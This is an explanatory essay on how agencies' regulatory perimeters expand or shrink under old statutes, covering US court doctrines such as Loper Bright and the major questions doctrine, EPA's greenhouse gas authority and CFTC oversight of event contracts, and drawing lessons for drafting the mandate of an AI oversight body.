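# Scope creep in delegated regulatory authority and its lessons for AI oversight bodies

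## What delegated authority is and how its scope changes

A legislature delegates authority when it passes a statute giving an agency the power to make or apply binding rules. In the United States, Congress has given the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) this power over air pollution and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) this power over securities markets. An agency's mandate is its set of tasks and powers. Its regulatory perimeter is the line between the products, firms or activities it may regulate and those it may not. Legislators define that line in words, usually with existing products in mind. When products change, an agency can end up regulating more than before without any new decision by the legislature, and this growth is known as scope creep.

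Governments that want to oversee artificial intelligence now face this problem. Several have set up AI safety institutes, which test advanced models and advise on their risks but usually have no power to compel developers. Some proposals go further and would create a licensing regime, under which nobody may carry on an activity without a regulator's permission. Whoever writes the mandate for either kind of body has to describe products that do not exist yet.

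### Why legislatures delegate

Congress usually delegates authority to agencies for their expertise. Agencies have technical staff who can work out the details of a program that legislators have only outlined, as the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2026) explains, and Congress can still amend the statute or repeal the rules afterwards. In a 1983 dissent quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Mechanisms for Agency Oversight After INS v. Chadha* (2026), Justice Byron White wrote that a Congress that declined to delegate would face "a hopeless task of writing laws with the requisite specificity." He also feared the opposite course, in which Congress hands all its lawmaking over to the agencies.

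A further reason has to do with time, and Callander and Krehbiel (2012), in *Gridlock and Delegation in a Changing World*, put it in mathematical form. In their model a policy *p* produces an outcome *x* = *p* + *ω*, where *ω* is the state of the world. At first *ω* is zero. Then a shock moves it to +*γ* or −*γ* with equal probability. Each legislator has an ideal outcome *i* and suffers a loss of (*x* − *i*)². Take the simplest case, in which the legislature has fixed *p* by statute and cannot muster the supermajority to amend it after the shock. A legislator's expected loss in the second period is

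½(*p* + *γ* − *i*)² + ½(*p* − *γ* − *i*)² = (*p* − *i*)² + *γ*².

Every legislator bears the extra *γ*², whatever their politics. If an agency may instead reset *p* after seeing the shock, it can cancel the shock and deliver its own preferred outcome *a* each time, so the legislator loses (*a* − *i*)². The legislator does better by delegating whenever (*a* − *i*)² is smaller than (*p* − *i*)² + *γ*². A legislator will therefore tolerate an agency whose aims differ from their own, and the larger the expected shock, the larger the difference they will accept.

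The full model's conclusions are less optimistic, because the legislators who control the agenda can exploit changing conditions to extract gains from the others. The model also assumes that the agency chooses only from policies the statute permits, and that everyone knows which policies those are. This assumption matters here because disputes about scope start when people disagree about what the statute permits.

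Critics also object to delegation because agency officials answer to voters less directly than legislators do and may write rules that Congress never intended. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, describes the difficulty as "information asymmetry" combined with "preference divergence": the agency knows more than the legislature that created it, and it may come to want something different. The knowledge that justifies the delegation also makes the agency hard to supervise. Legislators can limit the agency's discretion by writing more precise statutes, but new products more easily fall outside precise wording.

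### What an enabling statute contains

An enabling statute is a law that creates an agency or gives it powers. A US agency has no other source of authority. *Congress's Authority to Influence and Control Executive Branch Agencies* (Garvey and Stiff, 2023) cites the Supreme Court's statement that an agency "literally has no power to act" until Congress confers some. Most enabling statutes have a statement of purpose, definitions that fix what the law covers, a grant of powers, procedures for using them, and exceptions.

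One example, described in a review on the legal site Jotwell, is the Rivers and Harbors Act of 1899, which was meant to keep waterways open to shipping. Congress defined what the Act covered by forbidding anyone to obstruct navigable waters or throw "any refuse matter" into them. The Act let the Army Corps of Engineers permit discharges, provided they did not harm navigation.

Statutes vary greatly in how much they leave open. The LSU Law Center's *Enabling Legislation* says that some older state public health laws do little more than direct the health department to protect the public's health in whatever ways are appropriate. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Legislative Branch* gives a much narrower example, a 2007 energy act under which EPA sets a volume of renewable fuel each year within strict statutory limits. A health department with broad authority can respond to a disease that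 was unknown when the law passed, whereas EPA can use its authority to set fuel volumes for little else.

### Rules, cases, guidance and licenses

An agency can use its powers in four main ways, and it can extend its reach through any of them.

An agency can make a rule, which binds everyone in a class. US agencies mostly do this through the notice-and-comment procedure of the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. The agency publishes a proposal and the legal authority for it, typically takes comments for at least 30 days, considers them, and publishes a final rule with its reasons. The rule generally takes effect at least 30 days later. For significant rules, a White House office reviews both the draft and the final text. The process is slow, but an agency that wants to extend its rules to a new product has to name its statutory basis in public before it binds anyone.

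An agency can proceed case by case, by bringing or deciding a proceeding against a particular firm. Other firms then infer from the result where the regulatory boundary is. The Supreme Court held in 1947 that the choice between a general rule and individual cases belongs primarily to the agency's "informed discretion", as Garvey and Stiff note. A firm with a novel product may therefore not learn that it falls within the boundary until it faces a proceeding itself.

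Guidance is quicker than either. In an interpretive statement or a statement of policy, the agency explains how it reads the statute or how it plans to use its powers. It does not have to ask for comments first. Guidance does not have the force of a rule, but a firm that ignores it risks an enforcement case based on the same reading.

When an agency relies on enforcement, a firm can usually sell a new product until the agency objects. Under a licensing regime, the firm must wait for the agency to approve its individual application. Uncertainty about whether the agency's authority covers a product therefore delays the firm under licensing, whereas under enforcement it reduces the agency's control.

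### Four changes of scope, and non-use

People apply the phrase "scope creep" to four events that have different causes.

An agency may claim authority over a new field. *Old Statutes, New Problems* (Freeman and Spence, 2014) recounts how EPA applied the Clean Air Act to greenhouse gases when Congress had not changed the act's text for over twenty years. Similarly, officials used the 1899 navigation statute to protect shipping for about two-thirds of a century before the federal government, with the rise of environmental regulation, used it against industrial pollution.

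Existing rules may cover a new product without any official seeking more authority. The latest model of car is subject to the ordinary rules on the day it goes on sale. Bennett Moses uses this example in *Adapting the Law to Technological Change* to argue that most inventions require no change in the law. Better science can also bring products already on sale under existing rules. Congress barred the Food and Drug Administration from approving food additives that "induce cancer", and Freeman and Spence note that later research found at least a minimal cancer risk in many popular additives.

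Firms may design a product to fall inside or outside a law's wording. Callander and Krehbiel describe how managers of private equity funds take fees as "carried interest", a tax category originally used to encourage real estate investment, and so pay the lower capital gains rate. An AI developer could instead stay outside a law by training a model slightly below its compute threshold, the amount of computation above which the law covers a model.

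Lastly, the executive can change a body's mission without legislation, as the US Commerce Department did in 2025 when it renamed its AI Safety Institute and gave it new priorities. Presidents and agency heads have considerable room to move functions between offices, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025), but they must stay within existing statutes, and courts can stop a reorganization that violates them. A body without its own statute lacks much of that protection.

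These distinctions matter because a remedy for one problem can make another worse. A narrow grant of power restrains an agency that tries to regulate a new field, but it doesn't stop fund managers from arranging their pay around a tax category. It may even help them, since a sharp line is easier to design around than a vague one.

The opposite failure is non-use, in which an agency chooses not to exercise a power that its statute gives it. US courts can compel action that an agency has "unlawfully withheld" or unreasonably delayed, but the Congressional Research Service explains that courts cannot review a decision that the statute leaves to the agency's discretion. A legislature that writes "may" when it means "shall" therefore makes non-use hard to challenge.

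Freeman and Spence found that when an old statute fits a new problem poorly, agencies sometimes deliberately narrow their own jurisdiction and move in small steps, mindful of the courts and their political overseers. EPA, for example, extended its regulation to greenhouse gases but limited its reach. Congress had set the Clean Air Act's tonnage thresholds for ordinary pollutants, and applying them to carbon dioxide would have required permits from a great many small sources. EPA therefore issued a "tailoring rule" that confined the permit duties to large ones. But an agency can decline to use a broad power more easily than it can change a number in a statute, and in 2014 the Supreme Court rejected EPA's rewritten thresholds.

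### Why drafters miss, and in which direction

*Does Technology Require New Law?* (Friedman, 2001) describes at least three ways technology can unsettle a legal rule. It can change the cost of breaking or enforcing the rule, change the facts that justified it, or make its categories obsolete or meaningless. A drafter might guess at the first two changes, but the third is much harder to prepare for because the drafter can only use the categories that exist today.

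More careful drafting helps only up to a point. In *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change*, Mahoney and Thelen argue that rules can never be precise enough for every situation and that their writers cannot anticipate every setting in which others will apply them. They regard ambiguity as permanent, rejecting the view that it fades as rules become more formal. One of the studies they draw on shows that some people subject to a rule exploit its letter while violating its spirit. Even a drafter who understood today's market perfectly would still face firms that design their next products around the statute.

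*Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) calls a definition over-inclusive if it covers cases that need no regulation, and under-inclusive if it leaves out cases that do. Whether a case needs regulation depends on the regulation's objective. The purpose clause therefore matters, because if the legislature has not settled what harm it is worried about, nobody can tell whether a new product's exclusion from the definition is a gap or a deliberate omission.

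If an agency's mandate covers too little, officials who see a new harm are tempted to stretch it. If it covers too much, they must either burden harmless activity or leave the power unused, and firms cannot be sure how long officials will hold back. Freeman and Spence write that when an agency fails to act, the public may lose gains in health or safety that are hard to recover later, but that exceeding its authority confirms the worst fears about bureaucracy.

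Scholars disagree about how far an agency should be allowed to stretch an old statute. The Regulatory Review's *Institutional Gridlock* (2020) describes the objection of the legal scholars Adler and Walker that an agency exploiting an old law's ambiguity uses a past coalition's votes for policies the coalition may never have contemplated. The essay responds that such readings let the law follow the preferences of the people it now governs. Freeman and Spence add that the enacting Congress chose the agency as the statute's custodian, and that the agency is better placed than a court to update it. Adler and Walker's objection is strongest when Congress could readily legislate and has chosen not to. When Congress is deadlocked, refusing to let the agency adapt the statute also favors one side, those who gain from the old text.

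### Drift and conversion

Political scientists have studied that last point under the names drift and conversion. *Drift and conversion* (Hacker, Pierson and Thelen, 2015) defines drift as what happens when people deliberately hold a policy in place while its context shifts and alters its effects. The US minimum wage loses value as prices rise, so anyone who wants it lower only has to block an increase. Conversion occurs when political actors redirect a policy to purposes beyond its original intent. Congress passed the Sherman Act of 1890 to break up business trusts "in restraint of trade", and corporations then persuaded federal courts that union organizing restrained trade too. An agency that claims a new field is attempting conversion. Leaving authority unused can produce drift if officials or legislators keep the rules unchanged because the outdated result suits them.

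Whether to expect drift or conversion depends partly on who can block change. Where rules leave wide discretion, Mahoney and Thelen predict drift if opponents hold strong vetoes and conversion if vetoes are weak. Congress has many veto points, which suggests that American statutes will mostly drift. Freeman and Spence draw nearly the opposite lesson from the same gridlock. They argue that a Congress that cannot legislate cannot easily overrule an agency either, so the agency has more room to convert an old statute. The two accounts are compatible because deadlock in Congress blocks new statutes but not new readings of old ones. The effective veto over those readings often belongs to a court.

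A drafter who fears both errors should therefore start with mandates that new products have already tested, and find out in each case what changed, who changed it and who could have stopped them. Financial regulators such as the SEC, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which charters national banks, are sensible cases, mainly because crypto assets, event contracts (which pay out according to whether something happens) and fintech firms have each tested the limits of their authority. All three agencies also came in the top 5 percent when Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues (2024), in *AI-relevant regulatory precedents*, scored US federal agencies on five measures, including the number of restrictions in their rules and their fines against large companies. None of the measures concerns disputes over scope, so the ranking is only a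 guide to choosing cases. The drafter should turn to the choices for an AI body only after this diagnosis, and take them one at a time: what to define, who may update the definition, what happens to a new capability before the regulator decides, and which other authorities keep their power.

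## How courts decide whether an old statute covers a new product

When an agency applies an old statute to a new product, someone usually sues, and a court decides whether Congress gave the agency that power. US courts ask up to four questions. What is the best reading of the text? Is the matter so important that the agency needs clear authorization from Congress? Did Congress give enough guidance for the delegation to be constitutional? And did the agency follow the required procedure and explain its decision, including any change of position? An agency that loses on one of the first three needs a new statute. If it loses only on the fourth, it can usually try again with a better explanation.

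### What the text means

For forty years under *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), judges first asked whether Congress had directly addressed the question in dispute. If it had not, they accepted any agency reading "based on a permissible construction of the statute", even one they would not have chosen themselves. An agency could therefore expand what it regulated wherever a statute was ambiguous and the agency's reading was reasonable.

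*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended the practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The dispute began when a fisheries agency made herring boats pay for the government observers they had to carry, although the statute did not clearly allow this. The Supreme Court held that judges must use "independent judgment" to decide whether an agency has acted within its authority. Within three months, a trial judge rejected the Commodity Futures Trading Commission's reading of its statute in a case about the exchange Kalshi's election contracts.

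An agency's reading of a statute can still persuade a judge. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) lists the considerations from a 1944 case: how thoroughly the agency considered the statute, how sound its reasoning is, and whether its view has been consistent over time. An agency that claims authority over a new field will nearly always do badly on consistency.

Under *Loper Bright*, Congress can also give an agency more room by expressly authorizing it to define a term. One of the Court's examples was a law that requires nuclear firms to report defects that could create a "substantial safety hazard" and leaves the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to define that phrase by regulation. A judge reviewing such a definition asks whether the agency stayed within the limits Congress set and reasoned properly, not whether it chose the best definition. Words such as "appropriate" and "reasonable"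 can also leave an agency some latitude. But the court still decides the outer limits, so an agency authorized to define "advanced AI model" could not include spreadsheets.

### Whether the question is a major one

The major questions doctrine can defeat an agency even if its reading of a statute is plausible. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the U.S. Supreme Court required "clear congressional authorization" for a claim of extraordinary power. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) that in each such case the government claimed broad power on an uncertain statutory basis, and the context made the Court doubt a claim that the words might have supported. The Court declined to find authority for a vaccine mandate covering 84 million people in a statute about "safe and healthful working conditions", and declined to read a power to "waive or modify" student-aid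 rules as a power to cancel $430 billion of debt.

The Supreme Court has set no dollar threshold for a major question. It considers the money at stake, whether the agency has claimed the power before, and whether Congress tends to keep such decisions for itself. A large new market may not be enough to make a question major, since trial judges rejected the major questions argument when crypto firms raised it against the SEC.

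### Whether Congress gave enough guidance

The third question is whether the statute itself is a valid delegation. The Constitution gives federal legislative power to Congress, and under the nondelegation doctrine Congress may not hand that power to an agency without an "intelligible principle" to guide it. The Supreme Court has not struck down a statute for lacking such a principle since 1935.

In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court considered how much guidance Congress must give an agency. The Federal Communications Commission collects charges from telecom carriers to subsidize phone and internet service for poor and rural customers, among others, and the statute sets no rate or cap. The challengers argued that Congress had let an agency tax at will. The Court disagreed, six to three, finding that Congress had set both the general policy and the boundaries of the agency's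 power, partly because the Commission may raise only what is "sufficient" for services that meet the statute's criteria. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who dissented, has since called the test "relatively lax."

### Whether the agency followed procedure and gave reasons

Even an agency with clear authority must use the right procedure and act rationally. The leading case is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), which established that an agency needs reasons to repeal a rule, just as it does to adopt one. A safety agency had dropped a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts, and the Court held that it acted arbitrarily because it had not considered requiring airbags alone. An agency also acts arbitrarily if it relies on factors Congress did not intend it to consider or contradicts its own evidence.

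An agency may change its position, but under *FCC v. Fox* (2009) it must acknowledge the change and give good reasons for it. It must explain itself more fully if it now contradicts its earlier findings of fact. This requirement is one of the few legal checks that apply both when an agency gives up a power and when it expands one.

### Cigarettes

In 1996 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued rules to keep cigarettes away from minors. Its governing statute defined drugs and devices to include articles "intended to affect the structure or any function of the body." The agency concluded that nicotine was a drug and that a cigarette was a device for delivering it. The argument was strong on the wording alone, and *Chevron* was still in force.

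The Court nevertheless ruled against the agency, five to four, in *FDA v. Brown and Williamson* (2000). It read the definition together with the rest of the law. The statute required FDA to keep unsafe devices off the market, and the agency had itself found cigarettes dangerous, so the majority reasoned that FDA would have to ban them. But Congress had assumed that cigarettes would stay on sale when it passed six tobacco laws after 1965, on warning labels for example. FDA had also told Congress for decades that it had no authority to regulate cigarettes. Finally, the majority did not believe that Congress would delegate a decision of such "economic and political significance" in "so cryptic a fashion." The dissenters answered that the definition covered nicotine and that the statute's purpose was to protect health.

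The majority did not have to consider whether FDA had explained itself well, because it found that the agency lacked the authority it claimed. Congress granted that authority in a tobacco statute nine years later.

### Greenhouse gases

*Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007) arose from EPA's refusal to regulate greenhouse gases from new vehicles, which environmental groups had asked it to do in 1999. EPA argued that the Clean Air Act did not cover these gases and cited *Brown and Williamson* in support.

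The Court ruled against EPA, again by five to four. The Act defines an air pollutant to include "any" physical or chemical substance that enters the ambient air, and carbon dioxide is plainly one. The majority distinguished the cigarette case because EPA would have to regulate vehicle emissions but not ban cars, no later statute conflicted with that authority, and EPA had not spent decades disclaiming it. The majority acknowledged that the Act's drafters might not have foreseen global warming, but concluded that they had chosen broad words to give the agency "the flexibility necessary to forestall such obsolescence."

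The Court also rejected EPA's policy reasons for waiting, such as the risk of complicating foreign negotiations, because the statute made the decision depend only on whether the gases endanger public health or welfare. The Court told the agency to decide whether they do or give a scientific reason why it could not.

A drafter can infer from the two cases that a definition that uses the word "any" is more likely to cover a new product if the statute's remedies suit that product and Congress has not created a separate legal scheme for it. But the basis for this inference is narrow, because Justice Anthony Kennedy was the only member of both five-vote majorities.

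*West Virginia v. EPA* then showed that a court can limit how an agency regulates a pollutant even when the statute covers it. The Act required EPA to set limits for power plants that reflect the "best system of emission reduction." In the 2015 Clean Power Plan, EPA interpreted that system to include shifting generation from coal to gas, wind and solar. As Mark and Scher recount, nobody disputed that EPA could set performance standards for power plants. The question was whether "system" could mean the whole grid, and the Court held, six to three, that it could not without clearer words from Congress.

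### The endangerment finding in 2026

EPA had answered the question from *Massachusetts* in its 2009 endangerment finding, concluding that six greenhouse gases threaten public health and welfare. Skadden's *The Future of Climate Change Regulation and Litigation After EPA's Repeal* (2026) notes that a federal appeals court rejected challenges to the finding in 2012 and 2023, and that the Supreme Court declined both times to hear an appeal.

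In February 2026 EPA rescinded its 2009 endangerment finding and repealed all its greenhouse gas standards for vehicles. According to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program, EPA now reads the Act as covering only pollutants with immediate and direct local or regional effects. It also argues that emissions from new US vehicles are too small to endanger anyone and that regulating them is costly and futile. JD Supra's *9 Questions About EPA's Rescission of the 2009 Endangerment Finding* quotes EPA's view that the finding rested on a "profound misreading" of *Massachusetts*. EPA also contends that the national response to climate change is a question for Congress, according to the National Law Review's *Significant Step Towards Deregulation*. The agency is thus using the logic of the major questions doctrine to give up a power the Court had said it had.

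Twenty-four states and several cities and counties challenged the rescission in March. *GHG Emission Standards Face Federal Court Tests* (Jones, 2026) reports that the case was still pending on November 19. The challengers contest both EPA's reading of the Act and its procedure. Their central argument, according to Hopkins (2026), is that EPA may not withdraw a scientific determination without a reasoned explanation. In separate petitions, states and health groups object that the final rule relied on technical analyses EPA did after public comment had closed.

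The legal basis for the decision will matter as much as who wins. If the courts fault only EPA's procedure or reasons, the agency can try again. If they accept its reading of the statute, no later administration could regulate greenhouse gases under the Act, as the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program points out. Simply not using the power would leave it available to the next administration. *Massachusetts* is a precedent against EPA's position, though perhaps a fragile one. Georgetown Law's *From Massachusetts to Major Questions* notes that none of the five justices in its majority is still on the Court, while three of the four dissenters are.

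The government has taken inconsistent positions. In a case about whether Colorado communities may sue oil companies over climate damage, the Justice Department argued that such suits would displace EPA as the "primary domestic regulator" of greenhouse gas emissions. *A Supreme Court case may be slowing Trump's next climate rollback* (Chemnick, 2026) quotes an environmental lawyer who accuses EPA of trying to benefit from two incompatible positions.

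### The tariff decision and the divided Court

The major questions case involving the most money so far concerned the President's powers. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the President "regulate … importation" after declaring an emergency over a foreign threat. President Donald Trump relied on those words to impose tariffs on nearly every country, and at one point the total rate on most Chinese goods reached 145 percent. The government collected more than $200 billion, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026).

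In February 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court held, six to three, that the Act does not authorize tariffs. The six justices in the majority agreed on an ordinary reading of the text. The government could not name any other statute in which a power to "regulate" included a power to tax. When Congress delegates the power to impose tariffs, it names them and limits their rate or duration or requires an investigation first. Justice Elena Kagan counted nine verbs and eleven objects in the Act, which combine into 99 permitted actions, and noted that none of the 98 besides the disputed one raises revenue. No earlier president had used the Act to impose tariffs.

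The justices disagreed about whether the major questions doctrine added anything to this.

| Justices | Tariffs lawful? | Position on the doctrine |
|---|---|---|
| Roberts | No | The President needs clear authorization, even in an emergency |
| Gorsuch | No | The doctrine protects Congress's constitutional role, so Congress must speak clearly |
| Barrett | No | The doctrine is ordinary reading in context, and less obvious clues can suffice |
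| Kagan, Sotomayor, Jackson | No | The doctrine is unnecessary here because normal interpretation gives the same answer |
| Kavanaugh, Thomas, Alito | Yes | The doctrine should not apply in this foreign affairs setting |

Only three justices therefore relied on the major questions doctrine, and The Regulatory Review concludes that it now looks "more tenuous." That may overstate the change for domestic agencies. The three dissenters had joined earlier decisions that applied the doctrine, and the exception they proposed was for foreign affairs. An agency that claimed power over AI models under an old domestic statute could still face six skeptical justices. The outcome would be harder to predict if the government relied on a trade or national security law, because Roberts rejected the foreign affairs exception for tariffs but did not decide whether it covers other powers.

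Gorsuch and Barrett's disagreement matters for drafting statutes. Gorsuch would have judges require precise words for any major power. Barrett objects that judges should not impose what she calls a "clarity tax" on Congress if the most natural reading already grants the power. A statute whose structure and purpose make its scope evident, but which does not name the specific power, might satisfy Barrett but not Gorsuch.

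### The argument over these rules

Defenders of these rules say they return large choices to elected lawmakers. In his concurrence in the tariff case, Gorsuch argues that legislation is slow by design, and that laws needing broad support tend to last, so people can plan around them. Another argument is that a court's mistake is harder to undo when it favors the agency. If a court reads a vague statute too broadly, Congress can take the power back only by passing a new law, which the President can veto. If the court reads it too narrowly, Congress can grant the power with an ordinary majority and a willing President.

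Critics reply that Congress often chooses broad words on purpose. Kagan has argued that the Court used its clear-authorization rule in earlier cases to cancel delegations that Congress had approved. On this view, the doctrine disables old statutes when a new harm appears, which is when their breadth was supposed to help. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, accepts part of the Court's diagnosis because agencies have become hard for outsiders to understand. Changing one number in an air quality standard, for example, took three years, 700,000 comments and a 200-page preamble. But Caputo argues that the Court is restoring accountability by weakening expert government just as risks from climate change, pandemics and advanced AI require more of it.

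Much of the disagreement is about whether Congress will act once a court has returned a question to it. Defenders of the doctrine can cite tobacco, where Congress eventually acted, though critics can reply that it took nine years. Freeman and Spence saw gridlock as giving agencies more room, but it now restricts agencies if courts insist on new authorization that Congress cannot pass. The charge that the doctrine merely serves opponents of regulation is weaker after the tariff case, in which Roberts applied it against a Republican president's signature policy.

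### What the rulings mean for an AI statute

Mark and Scher have "no doubt" that a licensing regime for AI models would raise a major question, given that private investment in AI passed $100 billion in 2024. They conclude that no existing US agency has authority to restrict advanced models in general, though some may regulate particular uses, such as AI in aircraft or medical devices. Congress would therefore have to pass a new statute. The statute would have to make clear that the agency may, for instance, stop a developer from publishing a model's weights (the learned numbers that let anyone run it), but it would not have to list every measure.

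*West Virginia* suggests that a statute needs to define the agency's powers as well as the product it regulates. A statute that covered "frontier models" and told an agency to ensure their safety would invite a dispute over whether the agency could halt a training run. The tariff decision raises a similar problem about money. If an AI regulator is to fund itself through a levy on developers, Congress should grant that power explicitly. *Consumers' Research* offers a model for limiting the levy, under which the agency may collect only what is sufficient for a stated purpose.

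*Loper Bright* gives drafters a reason to state expressly that the agency may define key terms, since "frontier model" will mean something different in two years. Even then, under the major questions doctrine, a court could still doubt that Congress meant to let the agency use that power to bring ordinary business software into a licensing regime.

AI licensing also raises a free speech question, so meeting the lax standard for delegation may not be enough. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect AI-generated text that people use as a tool for expression, and probably algorithms, but not weights. The Supreme Court has not ruled on any of these. If a license to release a model counts as a prior restraint (a requirement to get permission before speaking), the statute would need to set clear standards for approval, require prompt decisions, provide access to a court, and put the burden on the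 government to justify a refusal. A mandate to license models "in the public interest" might not meet these requirements even if it passes the nondelegation test.

The duty to give reasons slows rulemaking. For a significant rule, each of the two White House reviews can take up to 90 days, and public comment can take 30 to 180 days. If both reviews run their full length, the total is 210 to 360 days, not counting the time to draft the rule and answer the comments. Mark and Scher warn that this is too slow for criteria that may go out of date within months, and recommend that Congress exempt an AI agency from the White House reviews.

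Faster rulemaking would also make reversals faster. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (June 2026), the Court overruled the 1935 precedent that had let Congress protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the President. Caputo treats this as part of the same movement as *Loper Bright*. An AI regulator with wide power to define its own terms would therefore probably change its definitions when the presidency changes hands.

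Under the Clean Air Act, EPA must regulate a pollutant from vehicles only once it finds that the pollutant is dangerous, so withdrawing the endangerment finding removed the basis for every standard that depended on it. Congress could avoid this in an AI statute by declaring certain capabilities dangerous itself and requiring the agency to act on them. But the agency would then need Congress to change the statute before it could stop regulating a capability that turned out to be harmless.

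## Event contracts and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission

An event contract pays a fixed sum if a stated event happens. Suppose an exchange lists the question "Will it rain in Chicago on Saturday?" One trader pays 60 cents for "Yes" and another pays 40 cents for "No." If it rains, the first trader receives $1, a profit of 40 cents. If it stays dry, the second trader receives the dollar. Ignoring fees, traders who think the chance of rain is above 60 percent expect to profit by buying "Yes" at 60 cents, and those who think it is lower expect to profit by selling, so people commonly read that price as a 60 percent chance of rain.

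The same event contract can be insurance for one buyer and a bet for another. The promoter of an outdoor concert can buy a contract that pays out if it rains to make up for lost ticket sales, while someone with no stake in the weather can buy it for fun. States regulate gambling, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as the price of wheat. Whether an event contract is a derivative or a wager therefore affects whether the CFTC or the states have authority over it.

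Exchanges registered with the CFTC have listed event contracts since the 1990s, according to the Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* (2026). Early contracts covered events such as insured property losses, bankruptcies and temperatures. Online platforms called prediction markets, led by Kalshi, now offer contracts on elections, Oscar winners, video game release dates and, above all, sports.

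### The law between 2000 and 2011

Before 2000, an exchange needed the CFTC's approval for every new futures contract, and had to show that trading in it would not be "contrary to the public interest." The agency read this standard as an economic-purpose test. It asked whether people could reasonably be expected to use the contract for hedging, or as a basis for prices, "on more than an occasional basis," so a contract that attracted only gamblers would presumably have failed.

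The Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000 abolished both the approval requirement and the public-interest standard for futures. Exchanges can now list a new contract without a review by declaring that it complies with the law, a process called self-certification. They may still ask for approval, but if they don't, it is up to the agency to object to a contract.

The Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis, added a broad definition of "swap", a type of derivative that banks had mostly traded privately. The definition includes any contract under which a payment depends on whether, or to what extent, an event occurs, if the event is "associated with a potential financial, economic, or commercial consequence." It covers a contract that pays out when a company defaults on its debts, and it may also cover a contract on a football final, because the game brings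 business to hotels. The CFTC has "exclusive jurisdiction" over swaps traded on exchanges registered with it.

Dodd-Frank also contained a provision on event contracts, which lawyers call the special rule. It lets the CFTC block an event contract that involves terrorism, assassination, war, gaming, or anything unlawful under federal or state law. The agency can add similar activities by regulation. Congress wrote that the CFTC "may determine" that such a contract is contrary to the public interest, so the agency is not required to review it. Congress also did not define "gaming."

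A year later the CFTC implemented the special rule through Rule 40.11, which went further than the statute. As written, the regulation forbids exchanges from listing any contract that involves, relates to or refers to one of the five activities, whether or not the agency has made a finding about that contract. Commenters had asked the CFTC to define gaming. The agency agreed that the term "is not susceptible to easy definition" and said it might define it in a later rulemaking, which it did fifteen years later.

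Exchanges thus had a statute that provided for case-by-case decisions, a regulation that banned whole categories, and no definition of the category that would matter most. This did little harm while new contracts were rare.

### The growth in listings

Registered exchanges listed an average of five new event contracts a year between 2006 and 2020. The Congressional Research Service counts 131 in 2021, a similar number in each of the next few years, and about 1,600 in 2025.

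A CFTC review of one contract can take 90 days. If the agency reviewed every new contract for the full period, the average number of open reviews would be the number of listings per year multiplied by 90/365. That average would be about one for five listings a year, 32 for 131 listings, and 395 for 1,600 listings.

That figure is an upper bound, because the special rule covers only some contracts and staff can consider similar ones together. Even if only one contract in ten needed a review, the agency would have 39 reviews open at once. For comparison, the Congressional Research Service describes about five in total since Dodd-Frank.

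The agency also has little time to decide which contracts to review. The final rule that it approved on December 4, 2026 sets out a timetable, which EconoTimes' *CFTC Establishes 90-Day Review Process for Certain Event Contracts* (2026) describes:

| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| Within 10 days of listing | The CFTC opens a review |
| Day 15 | The exchange receives the agency's written concerns |
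| Day 30 | The exchange responds, and may propose changes or safeguards |
| Day 60 | The head of market oversight may recommend an order |
| Day 70 | The exchange responds to the recommendation |
| Day 90 | The Commission may issue a final order |

If the Commission has issued no order by the end of the review, the contract may stay on the market. The Commission can extend the review only if the exchange requests or agrees to it. At 1,600 listings a year, about 44 contracts would be inside the ten-day window on an average day, and an understaffed agency would in effect approve any contract it did not have time to review. A contract on a single game, if listed a week ahead, would also pay out before the agency's written concerns were due, though an order could still stop similar contracts later.

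The system also relies on exchanges to tell the agency what they are listing. In November 2026, EconoTimes reported that the CFTC was examining whether Kalshi had properly notified it of proposed contracts.

Trading has grown even faster than the number of contracts. The CFTC's *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026) put volume on registered prediction markets at more than $25 billion in 2025, which is small compared with a futures market with a notional value of about $31 trillion. A Macquarie analyst counted $30.8 billion in consumer trading in November 2026 alone, according to Sieroty's *Kalshi attorney argues CFTC final rule makes Ninth Circuit ruling moot* (2026). The two counts may not cover the same platforms. Sports contracts made up $18.8 billion of the November total, slightly more than Americans staked with online sportsbooks that month.

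### The agency's reversal

Between 2020 and 2026, the CFTC went from resisting football contracts to suing states that tried to restrict them, although Congress did not change the special rule.

In 2020 the agency opened a review of contracts on the winner, margin of victory, and total points of National Football League games. Staff drafted an order finding that the contracts involved gaming and were contrary to the public interest. The exchange, ErisX, withdrew them before the commissioners voted, so the agency never formally decided whether a bet on football was gaming.

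The next major review concerned Kalshi's self-certified contracts on which party would control each house of Congress, which the CFTC barred in 2023. Its order depended on how it interpreted the word "involve." Kalshi argued that a contract involves gaming only if the underlying event is a game. The CFTC answered that a contract also involves gaming if trading it amounts to gaming, and that buying an election contract means staking money on the outcome of a contest. It added that many states forbid betting on elections, so the contracts also involved unlawful activity. The agency revived a form of the economic-purpose test that Congress had repealed for futures in 2000, and found that the contracts were of no use for hedging or pricing. It also worried about the integrity of elections.

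Kalshi sued, and in 2024 a federal district court in Washington ruled that the agency had exceeded its authority. The court held that "involve" refers to the event underlying the contract. Kalshi's contracts involved "elections, politics, Congress, and party control", none of which is on the statute's list. The list does include war and assassination, which gives the court's reading some support. Buying a contract is neither of these, so for them "involve" must refer to the event. The agency's best point was that "gaming" commonly means gambling, which the trader does.

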